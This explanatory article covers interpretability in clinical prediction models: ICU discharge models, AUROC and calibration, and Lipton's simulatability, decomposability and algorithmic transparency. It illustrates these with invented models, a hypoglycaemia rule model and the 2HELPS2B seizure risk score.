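# Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency in clinical machine learning

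## Prediction models in clinical decisions

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient but leaves the decision to them. *Evaluation Framework for Successful Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes it as ranging from simple reminders to complex risk prediction. Hospitals have used such software since the 1980s and now commonly run it inside their electronic records, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020).

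Much of this software now contains a prediction model, a mathematical rule that takes facts about a patient and returns the probability of an event such as death or readmission. In machine learning, a computer derives the rule from the records of past patients. In a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals, 70% used artificial intelligence to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Clinicians must decide how much weight to give a model's prediction, often without being able to see how the model arrived at it. Many researchers offer "interpretable" models as the remedy, though they mean different things by the word.

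### A discharge decision in intensive care

A clinician typically collects data, compares the patient with similar ones, and then chooses whether to watch, gather more data or intervene. *Machine Learning for Clinical Decision-Making* (Sanchez-Martinez, Camara and colleagues, 2022) describes this sequence for cardiology, but it fits most of medicine. Clinicians use a risk estimate at the comparison step.

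The estimate matters in discharge from an intensive care unit (ICU) because a patient who leaves too early may come back or die on the ward, while one who stays too long risks hospital-acquired complications and occupies a bed that someone else needs. Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-Driven Predictions of Readmission and Mortality for Improved Discharge Decisions* that on average about 7% of patients return to the ICU, with reported rates between 4% and 14%, and that physicians have no agreed tool for judging who is ready to leave.

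*Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* (Wu, Shirley and colleagues, 2025) presents a model for ICU discharge decisions, built from 17,852 admissions to the medical ICUs of the Cleveland Clinic. The model uses 26 items that ICU staff record routinely, including vital signs, laboratory results and breathing support. Every hour, it estimates the probability that the patient will leave the ICU and neither return nor die within 72 hours.

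One of Wu and colleagues' patients was a 61-year-old woman with chronic lung disease, cirrhosis and diabetes, whose lungs had failed after a rhinovirus infection. At 8 a.m. on her third day, the model's inputs showed that she was receiving high-flow oxygen through the nose and was not on a ventilator. The model's output was 28.1%, far below the cut-offs of 85% and 90% that the researchers tried. As she improved, staff moved her to an ordinary nasal tube. The probability rose on the morning of day five and stayed high. She left for a regular ward at 3 p.m. on day six, when the probability was 96.9%.

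Physicians on that unit decide on discharges at 8:30 each morning, so an 8 a.m. prediction would reach them in time. They did not see this one, because Wu and colleagues ran the model afterwards on stored records. In live use, physicians would consider the 28.1% alongside other factors, such as a pending endoscopy or a conversation with the family about the goals of care.

### How a model comes out of patient records

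Training uses labelled records, each pairing a patient's inputs with a label for what happened to that patient. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. A flexible model can achieve this partly by fitting chance patterns in those particular records, so developers hold back some records for testing. Wu and colleagues held back a fifth. They trained four types of model on the same task, which together cover most of what hospitals use.

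Logistic regression multiplies each input x by a weight b, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total z into a probability p:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a total of −2 gives 12%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. Each weight has the same effect on the odds whatever the other inputs are. If the weight on "receives high-flow oxygen" were −0.7, high-flow oxygen would halve the predicted odds of a safe discharge, because e^(−0.7) is about 0.5.

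A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is on a ventilator and, if not, whether the respiratory rate is above 25. Each path ends in a group of training patients, and the prediction for a new patient who follows the same path is the share of that group who had the outcome.

A tree ensemble combines many trees, often hundreds. A random forest averages trees grown on different random samples of the records. Boosting grows trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The model behind the 28.1% is a boosted ensemble that Wu and colleagues built with a program called LightGBM.

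A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives and applies a nonlinear function to it, and the last unit returns the probability. Heo and colleagues used a network that processes a patient's measurements day by day. It has a single layer of 32 units, which is tiny by current standards, but it still contains thousands of weights.

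### Ranking patients and getting the probabilities right

The usual measure of a prediction model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Suppose three patients who later returned to the ICU had predicted risks of 80%, 60% and 30%, and two who did not return had 40% and 10%. Pairing each patient who returned with each who did not gives six pairs. The model orders all but one correctly (30% against 40%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On their held-back records, Wu and colleagues measured 0.91 for the boosted trees, 0.81 for the random forest, 0.80 for the neural network and 0.78 for logistic regression.

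The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should have the outcome. If 40 do, the model underestimates their risk, however well it ranks patients. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives the extreme example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even women at very high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for cancer surgery.

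Calibration matters in clinical decisions because clinicians use probability thresholds to choose treatment. For the same tumours, they often recommend advanced surgery when the probability of malignancy is 10% or higher. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. A surgeon may find that ratio reasonable, but it holds only if about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a malignant tumour. Van Calster and colleagues therefore reject the idea that any particular AUROC makes a model useful, and ask developers to report calibration and a measure of clinical benefit as well.

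At the 90% cut-off, the ICU model's positive predictive value was 0.21, meaning that only about one in five of the predictions above the cut-off came true. In a well-calibrated model, at least nine in ten would have. Wu and colleagues describe the calibration as good, citing a Brier score of 0.254. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 0 or 1). Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% for every patient would score 0.25. Their calibration curve looks much better, with a slope of 0.90 against an ideal of 1, but it is hard to reconcile with the other two figures. It is safer to read the woman's 96.9% as a high position in the model's ranking than as a 97% chance of a safe discharge.

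### Transparent models and black boxes with explanations

A model is transparent if a person can understand how it works. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work out its prediction by hand, decomposable if each of its parts has a meaning, and algorithmically transparent if the behaviour of its training procedure is understood. An interpretable model has at least one of these properties by design. A black box is a model whose users cannot understand how it works, because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

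Developers can also keep the black box and use a separate method after training to explain its predictions, which is called post-hoc explanation. Wu and colleagues did this with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a single prediction among the inputs, and displayed the result as a chart of arrows. For the woman on day three, the absence of a ventilator raised the predicted probability of discharge, and the high-flow oxygen lowered it. A physician can check these effects, and both make clinical sense. But the chart does not show how the trees combined the two facts, so the model remains a black box, even if Wu and colleagues call the display an interpretable interface. Logistic regression would need no second method, because each input's contribution to the total is its value multiplied by its weight.

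Lipton grants that post-hoc explanations let developers explain their most accurate model without replacing it with a simpler one, but he worries that an explanation tuned to satisfy its audience can be plausible and wrong. He also points out that humans have none of the three forms of transparency. A physician's reasons for a discharge are also a post-hoc explanation, and colleagues routinely accept them. Anyone who demands more of a model than of a physician needs to justify the difference.

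### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's belief that a system's advice is good enough to act on, and researchers usually measure it by asking. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which the clinician's decision follows the advice, and an observer can record it case by case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review how experimenters measure the two and argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

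Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Suppose a model recommends discharge for ten patients and is right about eight of them. A physician who discharges all ten over-relies on the model in two cases, and one who keeps all ten in the hospital under-relies on it in eight. Reliance is appropriate when the physician discharges the eight and keeps the other two, which requires a way to tell them apart. Following every recommendation of a very accurate model would produce good results on average, but Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance, because the user is merely complying.

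Doctors can trust a model without following it, and they can also follow one they have little faith in because the unit is full and time is short. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the influences on reliance that are unrelated to trust. Over-reliance can also come from automation bias, which Sanchez-Martinez and colleagues define as the tendency to accept a computer's solution without looking for contradictory information. They cite evidence that correct computer advice improves human performance and incorrect advice increases human error. A design that raises trust in all of a model's predictions could therefore help patients when the model is right and harm them when it is wrong.

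### Why good test accuracy may not satisfy a clinician

Lipton argues that demand for interpretability persists because test scores leave out things people care about. If trust were only confidence that a model performs well, he observes, a good test result would be enough and interpretability would serve no purpose. Two omissions stand out in medicine.

Physicians want to know when a patient is fit to leave the ICU, but the training label in the Cleveland data records when a patient did leave and then fared well. A patient who was fit but had to wait for a bed therefore counts as not yet ready, and a model trained on that label partly reproduces the hospital's habits. When Wu and colleagues compared model and physicians over 1,986 patient-days in 2020, the two agreed on 84.5% of them. A rule that never recommended discharge would have agreed with the physicians on 89.5%, because they kept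 the patient on 1,777 of those days. Chart reviewers examined the 307 days of disagreement and judged the patient medically ready on 193. On another 61, the patient had a clinical reason to stay, often a pending procedure, which vital signs and blood tests do not show.

A model can also match its labels by learning the wrong pattern. Sanchez-Martinez and colleagues describe a neural network that seemed to detect poor blood supply to the heart from electrocardiograms. It had learned to detect background electrical noise that happened to be present in the sick patients' recordings and absent from the others. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Held-back records from the same source contain the same pattern, so relying on it improves a model's score on an ordinary test.

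The other omission is that a clinician's patients may differ from those in the data. Heo and colleagues trained their network on 50,261 ICU stays at a US medical centre, where its AUROC was 0.802. When they tested it on 4,852 stays at a Korean hospital, the AUROC fell to 0.756. A model can also perform worse on later patients. The boosted trees from Cleveland dropped from 0.91 to 0.85 on patients from April and May 2020, and their lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.13 to 0.03.

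Most developers never run such a check. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 1,263 studies of artificial intelligence for intensive care published up to June 2024. Only 24% tested a model outside the setting where it was developed, and 2% brought one into a clinical environment. Of the studies that developed a model, 46% used some version of MIMIC, the public database that Heo and colleagues used for training.

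Transparency helps more with one of these two problems than the other. A physician who can read a model may notice an absurd weight for asthma before anyone acts on it, but a fall in accuracy at a new hospital shows up only when someone tests the model there. Making an error visible also does no good if the clinician overlooks it. The question is therefore which form of transparency helps clinicians follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and how much accuracy, if any, they have to give up for it.

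## The three forms of transparency and where they come apart

Lipton wrote his 2016 paper because researchers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He concluded that they were using the word for several ideas, and he asked anyone who calls a model interpretable to define the term first. Later writers kept the names of his three forms of transparency but changed some of the meanings, so two clinical papers can now claim the same form for different reasons.

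### The whole model, its parts and its training

Lipton counts a model as simulatable only if a person can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human cognition is so limited that people can disagree by only a few orders of magnitude. Published limits still vary within that range. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) sets the limit at a regression with two variables, or a decision tree with two questions per patient and four endpoints. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which compared interpretable models on 216 data sets, classed decision trees as simulatable and allowed them up to six questions per patient and 64 endpoints.

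A large model can also be quick to use. A decision tree that takes every patient through ten yes-or-no questions, with each answer leading to a different next question, contains 1,023 questions and 1,024 endpoints. Lipton therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the number of steps per prediction. A nurse can check one patient's result by following ten steps, but a committee checking the tree for absurd predictions before the hospital adopts it has to read all 1,024 endpoints.

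A model is decomposable if its inputs, parameters and calculations each have an intuitive meaning. For example, a question in a decision tree might pick out all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150, and a weight in a linear model gives the strength of the association between an input and the outcome. A model is not decomposable if it has inputs that nobody can name or that developers have engineered beyond recognition.

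Lipton warns that even a readable weight can mislead, using the example of flu vaccination. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 older people and 200 of 1,000 younger people are vaccinated. Among the older people, 12% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the younger people, the figures are 3% and 5%. Vaccination is associated with a lower risk in both age groups, but in the pooled data 10.2% of the vaccinated catch flu and only 8.0% of the unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are older. A logistic regression gives vaccination a weight of about +0.27 without age as an input and about −0.6 with it. Both weights are correct as associations, but a clinician who reads the first as the effect of the vaccine will wrongly conclude that it raises the risk of flu.

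Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For every possible setting of its parameters, a model makes some amount of error on the training data, and these errors together form a surface with hills and valleys. For linear models, mathematicians understand the shape of this surface and can prove that training ends at a single solution, even on data that nobody has collected yet. This matters to a hospital that retrains a model automatically every month. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep neural networks, whose training methods work well in practice for reasons that researchers do not fully understand. (Health policy often uses "algorithmic transparency" for the publication of facts about a model, which is a separate matter and is better called disclosure.)

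### Linear models and neural networks

Lipton accepts the common assumption that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, but only for algorithmic transparency. A linear model with thousands of inputs is not simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to work through. The same goes for deep decision trees and unwieldy rule lists, so he denies that linear models, trees or rule lists are interpretable by nature.

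Lipton argues that neural networks are sometimes more decomposable than linear models. A network can take a patient's raw hourly heart rates as input. To match its accuracy, a linear model often needs hand-built inputs, such as the slope of the heart rate over six hours divided by its variability. Lipton cites his own work with Kale and Wetzel on clinical time series, where linear models approached the performance of recurrent networks (which read a sequence step by step) only by becoming less decomposable.

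This argument is narrower than it seems, because Lipton's own definition requires a decomposable model's inputs, parameters and calculations all to have a meaning. The network that reads raw heart rates has meaningful inputs, but nobody can say what its thousands of weights mean. It is fairer to say that neither model is decomposable in such cases.

### Three forms become three levels

The most consequential revision of Lipton's three terms came from Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications. They arranged the terms as nested levels, a relationship Lipton had not claimed. A simulatable model, they write, is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, and a decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

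They also redefined algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input data to any given output. This definition describes how a finished model makes a prediction, whereas Lipton was describing the procedure that produced the model. The change is incomplete, because their explanation still refers to the error surface of linear models and the heuristic training of deep networks. Belle and Papantonis (2021), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, repeat the newer definition and illustrate it with the nearest-neighbour method, which finds the most similar past case and predicts the same outcome. They reason that the model is algorithmically transparent because anyone can follow that procedure.

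Taken literally, the newer definition of algorithmic transparency would cover almost every model, because anyone who has a neural network's weights can trace each step from input to output. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues exclude neural networks by also requiring that mathematical analysis be able to explore the model fully.

Their survey includes a table that sorts families of models by level, and for most of the transparent families the level depends on size. A decision tree that predicts readmission to intensive care is simulatable if it has four questions about familiar measurements, because a physician can work through it unaided. With 60 such questions, it is only decomposable, because nobody can take in the whole tree but each question still makes sense. With 2,000 questions about complicated combinations of measurements, it is only algorithmically transparent, because people need mathematical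 tools to understand it. Regressions also drop to lower levels as developers add inputs and interactions between them. The lowest level is therefore defined mainly by the absence of simulatability and decomposability.

Tree ensembles, support vector machines and multi-layer neural networks are classed as failing all three levels of transparency at any size. But under Lipton's definition, support vector machines are a good example of algorithmic transparency. A support vector machine separates two groups of patients with the widest possible margin, and its standard training problem is convex, so any minimum the training procedure finds is the best possible solution.

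### Four invented models

Small cases make it easiest to check whether the levels nest. The four models below all predict whether a patient will return to intensive care after discharge.

Suppose a panel of physicians agrees on a point score with six items. It gives 2 points each for high-flow oxygen in the past day, a respiratory rate above 25 and an earlier return to the unit, and 1 point each for age over 75, new confusion and failing kidneys. The risk is 3% for a total of 0 to 2, 9% for 3 to 5, and 20% for 6 or more. A 78-year-old who needed high-flow oxygen yesterday and breathes 28 times a minute scores 5 points, so the risk is 9%. The score is simulatable, and every item and point has a plain meaning. But nobody can say whether the panel would have chosen the same points a week later, or whether better ones exist. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning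 models* (Sierra-Botero, Molina-Taborda and colleagues, 2024) uses risk scores as its example of simulatability and notes that most clinical scoring systems are also based on rules of thumb and expert opinion, without formal optimisation.

The next model is a decision tree that applies two tests to each patient's principal components. A principal component is a weighted sum of many measurements, with weights chosen by a standard procedure to capture as much of the variation between patients as possible. The tree checks, for instance, whether component 1 is above 1.3 and then whether component 2 is below −0.4. If software supplies the components, a person can easily work out the prediction. But a clinician could not say what a value above 1.3 means for component 1, because that component mixes 40 laboratory values and vital signs. The usual training method picks the best test at each step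 without looking ahead. Its steps are clear and repeatable, but it does not guarantee the best tree.

A logistic regression on 5,000 named billing codes has the opposite profile. Each input records whether a code such as "acute kidney failure" appears in the patient's file, and each weight shows how much that code raises or lowers the log-odds of a return. Some weights are awkward to read because several codes may describe the same heart failure and share its effect, but a person can still state what each weight means. Training penalises the squares of the weights, which guarantees exactly one best solution. The list of weights would fill 100 pages at 50 to a page, so the model as a whole is too large to be simulatable. But absent codes contribute nothing, so for a patient with 15 codes, a clerk with the list could add the 15 weights and a constant in a few minutes.

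Last comes a neural network with three hidden units. Its inputs are a fast respiratory rate (x₁), high-flow oxygen (x₂), decades of age above 50 (x₃) and new confusion (x₄). The nonlinear function in each unit replaces a negative sum with 0:

h₁ = max(0, 1.0x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ + 0.2x₄ − 0.2)

h₂ = max(0, −0.6x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.4x₃ + 0.7x₄ − 0.5)

h₃ = max(0, 0.3x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.1x₃ + 1.1x₄ + 0.1)

z = −2.5 + 1.0h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.9h₃

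For a 70-year-old with a fast respiratory rate, high-flow oxygen and no confusion, the units give 0.3, 0.6 and 0. The total z is −1.9, which the logistic formula converts to a risk of 13%. The calculation takes a few minutes with a pocket calculator. But h₂ rises with oxygen need and age and falls with a fast respiratory rate, a pattern that matches no clinical concept. Training from another random start could also produce a network with different predictions.

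| Model | Simulatable | Decomposable | Training procedure understood | Path from input to output understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-item point score | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Short tree on principal components | Yes, if software supplies the components | No | Partly | Yes |
| Regularised logistic regression on 5,000 codes | No by size; yes by steps for a patient with few codes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
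| Three-unit neural network | Yes | No | No | Yes, step by step |

Under Lipton's definitions, the three forms of transparency are not nested. The tree and the neural network are simulatable but not decomposable, and the point score is decomposable but not algorithmically transparent, because nobody understands the procedure that produced it.

If algorithmic transparency means understanding the path from input to output, half of the nesting is true almost automatically, because anyone who computes a prediction by hand follows that path. The other half still fails for the tree and the network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid this by requiring more than hand computation for simulatability. In their account, a simulatable tree must be small and have inputs whose meaning is easy to understand. This rules out the tree on principal components, and they exclude the network in their table in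 any case. The nesting therefore holds under their definitions, but only because they include decomposability in simulatability.

Lipton's separate definitions are more useful than their scheme for choosing a model. Their scheme has no term for what the tree on principal components offers, which is a prediction that readers can recompute but not assess. It also has no separate term for the transparency of the training procedure, although a hospital that retrains its models has good reason to ask about it. The scheme does capture how readers gradually find a model harder to follow as it grows, and in practice a small model with familiar inputs often does well on both simulatability and decomposability.

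### A rule model for hypoglycaemia

Clinical researchers often apply the labels without saying which version they mean. De La Cruz, Garnica and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable hypoglycemia prediction models through dynamic structured grammatical evolution*, claimed all three forms of transparency for models that warn people with type 1 diabetes of low blood sugar. They collected data from 24 patients of a Spanish hospital, who wore a glucose sensor and a smartwatch. The models use the previous two hours of readings to predict whether glucose will be below 70 mg/dL at a set time between 30 minutes and two hours ahead. At 30 minutes, they correctly identified about 95% of the low values and about 92% of the others.

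The training method, grammatical evolution, imitates natural selection. A computer generates 100 random formulas that obey a grammar, scores them on the training data, recombines the better ones, makes small random changes, and repeats this for 500 or 800 generations. The result is an if-then-else rule. One patient's rule for the 30-minute forecast predicts hypoglycaemia if both of these conditions hold:

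2G₀ − G₁₀ − S₁₅/G₅ < 86.861

C₀ − C₆₀ − 0.934/C₆₀ < 1.654

G is glucose, S is steps and C is calories burned, and the subscripts give the minutes before the prediction. Suppose glucose has fallen from 100 to 95 to 90 over the past ten minutes, the watch counted 190 steps 15 minutes ago, and calories burned have risen from 5 to 6 over the past hour. The left-hand sides are 78 and 0.81, so the rule predicts hypoglycaemia. If the latest calorie reading had been 8, the second value would have been 2.81 and the rule would not have predicted hypoglycaemia.

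De La Cruz and colleagues base the claim of simulatability on the form of the model, and for this rule the arithmetic bears them out. (Whether people can do such sums reliably is something that only a test with people can settle.)

Decomposability is harder to establish. The term 2G₀ − G₁₀ has a clear meaning, since it is what glucose will be in ten minutes if it keeps changing at the same rate. The term 0.934/C₆₀ has no evident meaning. It is proportional to the inverse of a calorie count, yet the condition subtracts it from a calorie count. De La Cruz and colleagues interpret the whole condition as a check for a sudden rise in activity and suggest that the patient might have been waking up, moving more or under stress. These are reasonable guesses about one patient's data, but they do not explain each parameter and calculation.

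On algorithmic transparency, De La Cruz and colleagues describe the steps of their method as clear and understandable, citing Lipton as well as Belle and Papantonis. The method meets Belle and Papantonis's newer definition but fails Lipton's, because its search is random and isn't guaranteed to find a unique or best formula. The researchers ran it 30 times and obtained a set of 30 expressions. They also changed the example used to illustrate the term. Belle and Papantonis offered the nearest-neighbour method as a transparent classifier, while De La Cruz and colleagues name K-means, which sorts cases into clusters and can give different results depending on where it starts.

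Billa and colleagues use the terms in yet another way, assigning each model one main form of transparency. They class trees and formulas found by search as simulatable, logistic regression and additive models (which sum one curve per input) as decomposable, and the nearest-neighbour method as algorithmically transparent. Under this scheme, the hypoglycaemia rule would probably get one label instead of three. Comparing such labels across papers without checking their definitions would be a mistake.

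### Modules and audiences

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, instead judge an interpretation by its predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the world), its descriptive accuracy (how faithfully the interpretation captures what the model has learned) and its relevance to a particular audience. They treat simulatability as one way to raise descriptive accuracy and define it relative to the person who will use the interpretation, so a nurse may not be able to simulate a model that a statistician can.

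Their example is a list of seven rules that predicts stroke within a year of a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Other researchers had derived it from the records of 12,586 patients. The rules apply in order, and the first one that fits a patient gives the risk. Patients over 60 with paralysis on one side of the body have a risk of 58.9%. The risk is 47.8% for anyone else with a cerebrovascular disorder, and 23.8% for anyone left who has had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief blockage of blood to the brain. Near the end of the list, remaining patients aged 70 or under have a risk of 4.6%.

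A person can apply this list in seconds, but its rules cannot be interpreted separately. The list gives a 65-year-old who has had a transient ischaemic attack a risk of 23.8%, but a doctor who looked only at the rule for patients aged 70 or under would report 4.6%. Murdoch and colleagues call a model modular if a meaningful portion of its prediction process can be understood independently of the rest. They count additive models as modular and allow that some neural networks are modular to a limited degree. Modularity is weaker than decomposability, which requires every part of the model to have a meaning.

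They have no counterpart to algorithmic transparency. The closest concept is stability, which requires that a model's parts not change much when the data change slightly. Stability is worth having alongside Lipton's notion. The regression on billing codes has a unique solution for any set of records, but a slightly different set could shift weight from one heart failure code to another. Retraining on several samples would reveal this problem, which a proof of uniqueness would not.

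The same model can also meet one reader's needs but not another's, because different weights are relevant to each. The 5,000 weights could help an auditor looking for signs of discrimination, but a physician at the bedside needs the 15 that apply to the patient.

### Interpretability as a means to other ends

The philosopher Krishnan goes further than any of these revisions. *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that "interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can judge whether a technical property is the right definition of it. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, still finds no formal definition of "interpretability" in artificial intelligence.

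One reply to the charge of vagueness is to define the term. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2021) defines interpretation as something one does to an explanation to make it more understandable. This definition is clear enough, but it describes work on explanations rather than a property of models, so it can't replace Lipton's three forms. Those forms answer the charge better because a reader can check each one separately, as with the four models above. The reader must still judge what counts as reasonable time or an intuitive meaning. Passing the check also does not establish that a model's users understand it in any fuller sense, and this is the part of Krishnan's objection that still stands.

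Her other argument is that people want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. She says that treating the black box as the problem turns interpretability into the goal and leads people to overlook other ways to achieve those ends. In a summary of her paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri (2021) stresses her distinction between the cause of an output and its justification. Describing which neurons fired when a person gave an answer gives its cause but not its justification. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that an algorithm serves fairness, trustworthiness and contestability better if it helps people understand why its decision is correct than if it is merely transparent.

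Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept, and transparency can still help people find reasons. By reading the pneumonia model, researchers caught its error of assigning low risk to patients with asthma. But her distinction applies even to the simplest of the invented models. A physician can see from the point score exactly why the total is 5, but can judge whether high-flow oxygen deserves 2 points only by looking at what happened to patients.

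## Simulatability: models a person can compute by hand

Neurologists have a real score for seizures, 2HELPS2B, that is the same size as the invented six-item readmission score. It applies to hospital patients who have an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have checked its risks against outcomes in thousands of patients. Seriously ill patients can have seizures without any visible movement, and only an EEG reveals them. Continuous monitoring costs a lot in staff and equipment, so hospitals need a way to decide how long to monitor each patient.

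### Six items and a total

The name 2HELPS2B is a mnemonic for the items, in the order of this table.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| A repeating pattern faster than 2 hertz (two cycles a second), other than slow waves across the whole brain | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges: isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Lateralised patterns: repeating discharges on one side of the brain or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 |
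| "Plus" features: extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of a lateralised pattern | 1 |
| Seizure in the past: a history of epilepsy, or a recent event that looked like a seizure | 1 |
| BIRDs (brief potentially ictal rhythmic discharges): short bursts of rhythmic activity that may be part of a seizure | 2 |

This example is adapted from Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*. A patient's arm twitched before the EEG, and the first hour of recording shows discharges on the left side of the brain, about one a second. The twitching counts as a possible seizure and adds 1 point. The discharges are a lateralised pattern and add another. None of the other items is present, so the total is 2.

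A table converts the total into a risk of seizure: under 5% for a total of 0, 12% for 1, 27% for 2, 50% for 3, 73% for 4, and 88% for 5 or more. These figures fit the logistic formula if z is the total minus 3. This patient's total is 2, so z is −1 and the risk is 1 / (1 + e), or 27%. Each further point multiplies the odds of a seizure by e, or about 2.7. Clinicians don't have to compute an exponential at the bedside, because they can read the risk from the table.

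The total also determines the recommended length of monitoring. The first hour is enough for a total of 0, but the recommendation is 12 hours for a total of 1 and at least 24 hours for a total of 2 or more. This patient should therefore be monitored for at least 24 hours.

The whole procedure takes at most 13 steps: six yes-or-no checks, up to five additions and two look-ups. A clinician who only wants the length of monitoring can stop counting at 2 points. BIRDs alone score 2, and any "plus" feature also brings the total to at least 2, because it occurs only with a lateralised pattern, which itself scores a point.

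Someone must read the EEG before these steps begin, and that is the difficult part. Struck and colleagues advise hospitals that adopt the score to train their readers in the standard terminology for EEG patterns. Even the item that needs no EEG depends on a definition. Struck and colleagues count any history of epilepsy, whereas Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues (2026), in *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness*, counted only seizures in the 30 days before the recording. A patient with long-standing epilepsy, no recent seizure and no scored EEG findings in the first hour would score 1 by the older definition (12 hours of monitoring) and 0 by the newer one (one hour). Checking the addition is easy but would not reveal this difference.

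### The score's risks in new patients

Struck and colleagues tested 2HELPS2B on patients whose data had not been used to develop it. They reviewed the records of 2,111 adults who had at least 12 hours of EEG between 2012 and 2019 at five US centres and one in Brussels. They excluded patients monitored after cardiac arrest and those admitted for planned epilepsy monitoring. Seizures occurred during monitoring in 471 of the 2,111 patients (22%).

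| Total | Predicted risk | Observed in the 5,427 original recordings | Observed in the 2,111 new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

Struck and colleagues set a target in advance: the typical gap between predicted and observed risk should be below 5 percentage points. The gap was 4.0, although the 95% confidence interval extended to 6.2. Among new patients who scored 1 or more, seizures were somewhat more common than predicted. The AUROC was 0.80, compared with 0.82 in the original data. *Validation of the 2HELPS2B Seizure Risk Score in Acute Brain Injury Patients* reports a similar AUROC of 0.81.

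The totals in the table come from the entire recording, so clinicians don't have them when deciding how long to record. Struck and colleagues therefore recalculated the score from the first hour alone, leaving out patients who had already had a seizure by then. Among the remaining 1,501 patients, the risk of a later seizure was 3.1% for the 594 with a total of 0, 12.0% for the 597 with a total of 1, and 26.6% for the 310 with a higher total.

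To turn these risks into monitoring times, they used 1,253 patients from two hospitals that had logged the minute of the first seizure. They looked for when the chance of a seizure still to come within 72 hours dropped below 5%. This took no extra time for a total of 0, 10 hours for a total of 1, and 19 hours for higher totals. They rounded the last two up to the customary 12 and 24 hours. If staff follow the recommendations, they will miss a seizure in about 3% to 4% of patients. The estimate is least certain for patients with the highest totals, where the interval runs from 0.3% to 8.6%.

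The 5% limit is a judgement about acceptable risk. A hospital that prefers 2% can instead use times of 3.3, 29 and 30.3 hours. At 2%, the distinction between a total of 1 and a higher total hardly matters.

The validation covers only patients whose doctors had ordered a long EEG, and Struck and colleagues treated anything missing from the records as absent. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied the score to 670 routine EEGs at a hospital in Taiwan, most of them only 20 to 30 minutes long. The share of recordings followed by a seizure rose from 12% at a total of 1 to 100% at 4 or more, but only five recordings scored that high. An earlier seizure was the most common item, present for 44% of the recordings, while lateralised patterns and isolated discharges each appeared in about 11% to 12%,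 so the total often reflected little more than the patient's history.

### Forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and operation counts

Researchers test simulatability by asking people to predict a model's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two kinds of test, which Hase and Bansal distinguished in 2020. In forward simulation, a person sees an input, together with the model or an explanation of it, and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the new output after the input changes.

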